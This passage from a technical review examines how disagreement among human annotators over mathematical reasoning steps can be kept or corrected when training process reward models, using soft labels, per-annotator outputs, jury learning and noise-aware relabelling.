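Later researchers decided how to count neutral steps before training. Zheng and colleagues counted them as positive when they trained a reward model on PRM800K. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) took "neutral" to mean that a step was free of errors but not the best way forward. They gave every step three yes-or-no labels, for its mathematics, its consistency with the problem and earlier steps, and its overall correctness.

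| PRM800K label | Zheng and colleagues | Pala and colleagues: mathematics, consistency, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Yes, yes, yes |
| Neutral | Positive | Yes, yes, no |
| Negative | Negative | An AI model decides, with at least one "no" |

The same human judgment becomes a positive target in one project and a negative overall target in the other. Pala and colleagues' reading is closer to the instructions in Lightman and colleagues' appendix, and it records that the step was true. Their model, PathFinder-PRM, scored 65.2 on ProcessBench when trained only on PRM800K, compared with 58.5 for the previous best model trained on the same data.

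This gain can't be attributed entirely to how they interpreted neutral labels, because they also had an AI model relabel the negative steps, and their reward model checks for errors before it gives an overall score. On a separate test of whether models notice redundant steps, the ability that neutral labels should help with most, PathFinder-PRM scored only slightly higher than the earlier model (51.5 versus 48.6).

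The relabelling may also have removed some useful disagreement. Pala and colleagues dropped examples in which a person had rejected a step but the AI model found nothing wrong with it. Some of those rejections were surely mistakes. But OpenAI had told labellers to reject steps that took too long to verify, so some of the rejected steps were probably correct but badly explained.

Lightman and colleagues reduced their labels further when they used their large reward model to label training data for smaller ones. They marked a step as incorrect if the large model gave it more than a 20 percent chance of being negative. A step with a 25 percent chance was therefore labeled incorrect, and the label did not record the probability.

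### Training on noisy labels

Much of the recent work on noisy step labels concerns noise from sources other than disagreement between annotators. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied noise from an automatic labeling method in which a model finishes a solution eight times from a given step. A wrong step passes if the model later repairs the mistake, and a correct step fails if all eight attempts go wrong afterwards. The automatic labels matched human labels from PRM800K only 61 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model that wrote the continuations.

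Xie and colleagues first had a language model look for attempts that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step, and stopped counting those as successes. This raised the accuracy of the labels to between 67 and 71 percent. They then trained a reward model, had it rescore every step and replaced a label $\tilde{y}$ with the model's score $r$ wherever the two were far apart:

$$\tilde{y}_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r - \tilde{y}| > \delta \\ \tilde{y} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

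With δ at 0.3, a step with label 1 and score 0.8 keeps its label, while the label of a step with label 1 and score 0.35 changes to 0.35. The relabeling was repeated with δ at 0.2 and 0.1.

The average score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second. Problem solving improved less. With the largest model tested, choosing the best of eight solutions gave 71.5 percent correct answers with the original labels and 75.9 percent after both corrections. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8 percent without a reward model.

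The replacement rule would be risky for human labels. Xie and colleagues assume that when the model and the label differ strongly, the label is more likely to be wrong. If a few annotators apply a stricter standard than the rest, the model will mostly learn the common standard, and the rule will overwrite the stricter annotators' labels. The new label of 0.35 reflects the model's confidence rather than how people voted, although it may look like a soft label.

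*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of reasoning about images and text, gives a formula for how random label errors disturb training. Let $q$ be the probability that a step's label should be positive, and η the chance that noise flips it. Apart from a factor for the model's internal representation of the step, the average squared size of the training signal for a well-fitted model is

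$$(1 - 4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta$$

The first term reflects real uncertainty about the step, and the second is noise that affects every step equally. For a nearly certain step with q = 0.99, the value is about 0.01 without flips and 0.106 when 10 percent of labels flip. The formula gives a squared size, so with flips, a step that should barely affect training typically pushes the model a little over three times as hard. The researchers say that real noise varies from step to step, so a constant flip rate is a simplification. They found flip-like behaviour mainly in steps that the automatic method had marked positive based on only a few continuations that happened to succeed.

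Five human votes that split 3–2 fit this formula in two ways. The step may be correct, with each annotator having a 40 percent chance of getting it wrong (q = 1, η = 0.4). Or 60 percent of competent annotators may accept it, with nobody making a mistake (q = 0.6, η = 0). The formula gives 0.4 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, but both predict the same votes. A developer who applies a noise correction to such a step assumes the first case and can't check that assumption from the votes alone.

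## Training on the full spread of judgments

When five annotators split 3–2 over a proof step, a developer doesn't have to choose one label. Some researchers in language processing argue for keeping all five votes, both in the data and in the model. This perspectivist approach grew out of tasks such as recognising hate speech, detecting irony and interpreting ambiguous sentences, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from such tasks.

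### The case for keeping disagreement

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes experiments in which online workers read medical sentences and chose the relation between two highlighted terms. Workers agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that described how, with antibiotics in short supply during the Second World War, people fought typhus by using DDT on the insects that spread it. A reader who wonders why the shortage mattered will infer that antibiotics treat typhus, while a more literal reader will find no relation stated.

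Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is informative because it can reveal a vague sentence, a badly chosen set of labels or a careless worker. They reject several common assumptions about annotation, including that every item has one correct reading and that one annotator per item is enough. They also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because the guidelines forced people into choices they may not have thought valid.

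They do exclude some dissenters, though. They label a worker low quality if the worker consistently departs from the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. By that rule, an annotator with an unusually strict standard stays only if a few colleagues share it.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a similar case for language processing as a whole. She argues that treating all variation as error assumes a single true label, while some variation comes from subjectivity or from several plausible answers. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish weak and strong versions of the approach. Weak perspectivism collects several judgments but may still combine them into one label, so ProcessBench would qualify. Strong perspectivism keeps all the judgments through training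 or testing.

Cabitza and colleagues support their case with a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 medical images. No radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of the images. The researchers take this as a sign that the majority label represented almost nobody. But the same figure could arise if each radiologist made mistakes on at least 11 percent of the images and the majority label was correct on those images.

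Most step labelling has discouraged annotators' subjectivity, an approach that the survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* contrasts with encouraging it. OpenAI and DeepMind, for example, admitted only people whose answers matched their researchers'. Anyone who trained on the votes of such a group would get a narrower spread of judgments than exists among competent people generally.

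### Soft labels

A process reward model usually learns by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model's score moves away from the label. In the form that *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes, each step's label is either 1 or 0. A soft label replaces it with $q$, the share of annotators who accepted the step. If $p$ is the model's score, the penalty is

$$L = -\big[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

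With a majority label, a 3–2 vote for the step gives q = 1, and the penalty keeps falling as p approaches 1. With a soft label, the same vote gives q = 0.6, and the penalty is lowest at p = 0.6, so training lowers a score of 0.9 and raises a score of 0.5.

Cabitza and colleagues mention an easier way to get the same result as soft labels: copy each item once for every vote. Three copies labelled 1 and two labelled 0 give a total penalty of −3 log p − 2 log(1 − p), which is five times the soft-label penalty.

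When each step goes to one annotator picked at random, the penalty averaged over the possible annotators is again the soft-label penalty. Suppose a model sees thousands of steps of the form "the other case is similar", each labelled once. If 60 percent of annotators accept such steps, the model should learn a score near 0.6, provided it doesn't memorise individual steps. A dataset with one label per step can therefore preserve the spread of opinion across similar steps, whereas a majority vote removes it. However, single labels can't show how often two people differ over the same step.

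Soft labels also suit first-error data. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training set as solutions each labeled with one first-error position. Suppose two experts choose step 3, two choose step 5 and one finds no error. Zheng and colleagues would discard this solution, but a soft target would put 0.4 on step 3, 0.4 on step 5 and 0.2 on "no error". The share of experts who consider the solution sound so far would be 1 at steps 1 and 2, 0.6 at steps 3 and 4, and 0.2 from step 5 onwards.

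The reported gains come from tasks other than judging reasoning steps. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports that Fornaciari and colleagues improved a model's main predictions by having it predict the vote shares as a side task. This helped even in labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, where most people would expect a right answer. Cabitza and colleagues cite work on images by Peterson and colleagues, in which accounting for annotators' disagreement helped models generalise. The word-labelling result is probably the closer of the two to judging mathematical steps.

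### One output per annotator

Vote shares hide who voted which way. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept that information by training one model with a separate output for each annotator. The shared part, a language model called BERT, turns text $i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$. Each annotator $j$ then has a small layer of his or her own. For a yes-or-no label, this amounts to

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(w_j \cdot h_i + b_j), \qquad L = \sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell(y_{ij}, p_{ij})$$

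Here $p_{ij}$ is the predicted chance that annotator $j$ says yes to text $i$, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss $L$ adds up the cross-entropy $\ell$ between each prediction and the label $y_{ij}$, counting only the annotators in $A_i$, who labelled text $i$. Everyone's labels train the shared part, while $w_j$ and $b_j$ capture how annotator $j$ differs from the others. The single answer for a text is the majority of its predicted labels.

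One study compared two models on 27,665 social-media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. It scored how well each model predicted the majority label using F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that were flagged, on a scale up to 100. The model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. The model with a separate output for each annotator scored 59.5, even though it hadn't trained directly on the majority labels. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more hateful posts.

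On six emotion-labelling tasks, the new model did better on two and worse on four with all 82 annotators. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four and worse on two. The ranges across repeated runs mostly overlapped, so these results show little more than that the method didn't clearly hurt performance. The evidence that the model can predict disagreement was firmer. On hate speech, the variation among its outputs tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence. The extra outputs added less than two minutes to a training run of about 20 minutes.

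A process reward model could use this design even if each step has only one label, because the design requires only a record of who labelled what. PRM800K includes anonymous labeller codes, so a developer could train a model with a separate output for each labeller and look for people who reject unexplained steps far more often than others do. This comparison assumes that labellers received similar steps. If one person saw mostly Olympiad problems, their output might look stricter only because the problems were harder.

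Annotators who gave few labels are a problem for this design, as the emotion tasks showed. To address this, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), a study of subjective language tasks, groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. The grouped models outperformed both majority-label training and one model per annotator. Grouping may suit step labels, since the disputes over proofs seem to involve a few recurring preferences, such as how much a writer may leave out.

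### Choosing whose votes count

Once a model can predict each person's label, a developer can decide whose predictions to use. In the method of Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, the developer sets up a jury by reserving seats for labellers with certain characteristics. The system repeatedly fills the seats at random with suitable labellers from the dataset and predicts how each would vote. The verdict is the median of the juries' average votes:

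$$v(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{t=1,\dots,N}\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{s=1}^{J} \hat{y}_{a(t,s)}(x)$$

There are $N$ juries of $J$ members, and $\hat{y}_{a(t,s)}(x)$ is the predicted vote of the person in seat $s$ of jury $t$ on item $x$.

Suppose the model predicts that teachers would give the proof step with the missing odd case an average score of 0.3 and that researchers would give it 0.9. A jury of four teachers and two researchers would then give the step about 0.5, and a jury of two teachers and four researchers would give it about 0.7. With a pass mark of 0.6, the step fails with the first jury and passes with the second, although the labels and the model are the same.

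Agreement with the majority label would be a misleading measure of this method, because the developer deliberately chooses a different reference. The method's advantage is that this choice is explicit. Without collecting new labels, a developer could select instructors as the annotators for a tutor in a first course on proofs, or researchers for a research assistant. With a majority label, the choice is hard to see or undo once the developer has discarded the individual votes.

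### The 2025 contest on predicting annotators

In 2025, fifteen teams entered the third edition of Learning With Disagreements, a contest that tests systems on shared datasets. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tasks, which were to predict the vote shares for each item and to predict each annotator's own label. The data included sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and the sentence pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected for VariErr.

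The three best teams in the vote-share task all predicted individual annotators first and derived the shares from those predictions. Individual predictions were much harder on some datasets than on others:

| Dataset | Annotators | Error rate of a baseline giving the most common label | Best team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, nine languages | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| VariErr sentence pairs | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% |

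On the irony data, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators made the task harder. The same four people labelled all of VariErr, and the best systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which probably made the labels easier to predict. Step-labelling projects that rely on a small, stable panel of experts resemble VariErr more than the irony data.

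The overall winner found that showing its language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels produced large gains, while information such as age and gender added almost nothing. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model. If the winner's result carries over to mathematics, a sample of someone's past step labels would help more than a description of their background.

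The contest doesn't show how much training on the full spread of judgments improves on training on majority labels, because its only baselines were random guesses and the most common answer. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict the judgments of new annotators. The organisers used only the first round of VariErr, so the systems got credit for predicting some labels that the annotators later stopped defending.

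### Five votes on one step

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a process reward model trained on several annotators' separate judgments of each step, though one could exist under another description. The evidence for such a model therefore comes from other tasks, and its likely effects have to be worked out through examples.

Suppose a reward model scores nine steps of a ten-step solution at 0.98, and three of five annotators accepted the remaining step. If the model learned from the majority label, it might also score that step at 0.98, and the product of the step scores would be about 0.82. If it learned the soft label, it would score the step at 0.6, and the product would be about 0.50. A rival solution with ten steps at 0.94 scores about 0.54, so it ranks higher only with the soft label.

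Whether that's an improvement depends on why two annotators rejected the step:

| Why two of the five rejected it | Example | A suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| They slipped | They misread a sign in a correct calculation | 1 |
| They read it differently | They took "120 − 55 = 65" as a simplification of the line above | None until someone clarifies the step or the instruction |
| They hold a stricter standard | They want the odd case written out | 0.6, or the share among the readers the developer cares about |

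The soft label is 0.6 in every row, so it penalises a correct calculation that two people carelessly marked wrong as much as a real gap in a proof. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem for the whole approach. Outputs for individual annotators help a little, since a strict standard recurs across similar steps and a slip usually doesn't, but they can't show the reason for a single vote.

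Multiplying soft scores also goes wrong when the same people keep dissenting. Suppose a solution has two disputed steps, and the same two annotators reject both. Three of the five accept the whole solution, but multiplying the soft labels gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With an output for each annotator, a developer can multiply each person's step scores first and average afterwards:

$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{a,i} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} p_{a,i}$$

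Here $p_{a,i}$ is annotator $a$'s predicted acceptance of step $i$, $A$ is the number of annotators and $n$ is the number of steps. The first expression gives 0.6 if the model predicts all five people correctly. This is a good reason to prefer annotator-level models to soft labels for long solutions. As more steps depend on one shared preference, the product of soft labels falls further below the share of people who would accept the whole solution.

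### Fractions that don't come from people

Many process reward models already train on fractions, but these are not shares of annotators' votes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) names human annotation, sampled continuations and automated judges as the common sources of step labels. When the labels come from sampled continuations, a step's score can be the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains.

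If a solution claims that 12 × 15 = 170 and the model corrects the error in three of five continuations, the step scores 0.6, but any five annotators who checked the multiplication would reject it. A correct first step in a very hard problem could score 0.2 because the model usually fails later, even though all five annotators would accept it. The fraction measures how often one model succeeds from that point, so it doesn't measure whether annotators would agree.

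Some developers don't keep the fraction either. *ReARTeR* (2025), which trains a reward model for systems that look up documents while reasoning, turns every score above 0.5 into a 1 and the rest into 0. The final labels therefore look like majority votes, even though no annotators voted on the steps.

### Reasoning models as predictors of disagreement

If language models could predict where people would disagree, developers could get a spread of judgments without paying annotators for it. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They focused on models trained on verifiable rewards, which a model earns when a program can confirm its answer, as in mathematics or coding. They compared these with ordinary chat models built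 from the same base models.

Each model estimated what share of annotators would say yes. On items where annotators had split heavily, the models trained on verifiable rewards came closer to the actual share in only 18 percent of comparisons. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual share on these items. The first three columns are averages over five model sizes, with no examples in the prompt. The last column is for ModernBERT, a small model trained on thousands of vote shares.

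| Task | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, written reasoning | Trained on verifiable rewards | Small model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot helpfulness | .272 | .202 | .240 | .094 |
| Hate speech | .233 | .207 | .222 | .246 |
| Positive emotion | .294 | .237 | .260 | .148 |
| Negative emotion | .279 | .217 | .261 | .153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | .223 | .193 | .246 | .138 |

The loss is clearest against chat models that also wrote out their reasoning, so reasoning itself isn't the cause. Against chat models that answered directly, the models trained on verifiable rewards did better on four of the five tasks in this table, but worse on four of the five when the prompt included examples.

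None of the language models did well. Ni and colleagues chose these items so that the minority always made up between a third and a half of the votes. Always answering "half" would therefore give an error of at most .167, which is lower than every figure in the first three columns. The small model's error was below .167 on four tasks, perhaps partly because it learned to give answers near half.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model diverged. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning of the model trained on verifiable rewards focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. The chat model's reasoning dealt more with how people differ. The researchers suggest that training on problems with one right answer may cause this difference. That fits the results, but they didn't test it directly.

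The finding matters for step labels because developers often use reasoning models as judges, as Kim and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did. A judge that assumes a single reading of the guidelines would probably label a step confidently even when people disagree about it. Still, none of Ni and colleagues' tasks involves mathematics, where these models have had the most practice and might be better at predicting what people will accept.

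### Truth by vote, and the cost of voting

The main objection is that votes don't make a false step partly true. If two of five annotators accept the claim that 2⁵ · 10⁴ equals 200,000, the soft label is 0.4, but the claim is still false. Aroyo and Welty concede this, since they call truth relative only "outside mathematics".

The share of votes for a step is the wrong measure of confidence, so 0.4 is a poor target even if it's meant to express confidence rather than truth. Suppose annotators are right 80 percent of the time, make independent mistakes, and see as many correct steps as incorrect ones. A step with a 3–2 vote in its favor then has a 0.8 probability of being correct, and one with a 4–1 vote has a probability of 0.985, although the vote shares are 0.6 and 0.8. For a question of fact, the probabilities from Dawid and Skene's method are a better target than the share of votes.

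The objection is much weaker for acceptability. For the odd-case step, there is no fact about whether "similarly" is enough, at least until someone specifies the reader, so the share of competent readers who accept the step is a reasonable training target. PRM800K's negative label mixes whether a step is true with whether it is explained well enough. Projects that want soft labels would do better to ask about truth and explanation separately, settle disagreements about truth, and keep the votes on explanation.

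Collecting the votes takes a lot of labour. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the distribution of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence, and Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 for yes-or-no questions. Grading the 200 proofs in Hard2Verify once took about 300 hours, so 12 independent gradings would take about 3,600. Five votes take less work but give only a rough estimate of the spread. If 60 percent of competent people would accept a step, a panel of five splits 3–2 in favour only 35 percent of the time.

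One way to save money is to collect extra labels only where annotators disagree. Suppose two people label every step, and three more label it when the first two differ. If the first two agree on 72 percent of steps, the average is 2.84 labels per step instead of five. But two people can agree by chance. On a step that 60 percent of annotators would accept, two annotators agree 52 percent of the time, so more than half of such steps would get no extra labels. A model with a separate output for each annotator could find some of these steps by flagging those where it predicts disagreement. Collecting five labels on a small random sample of the steps where the first two agreed would show how many the model still misses.
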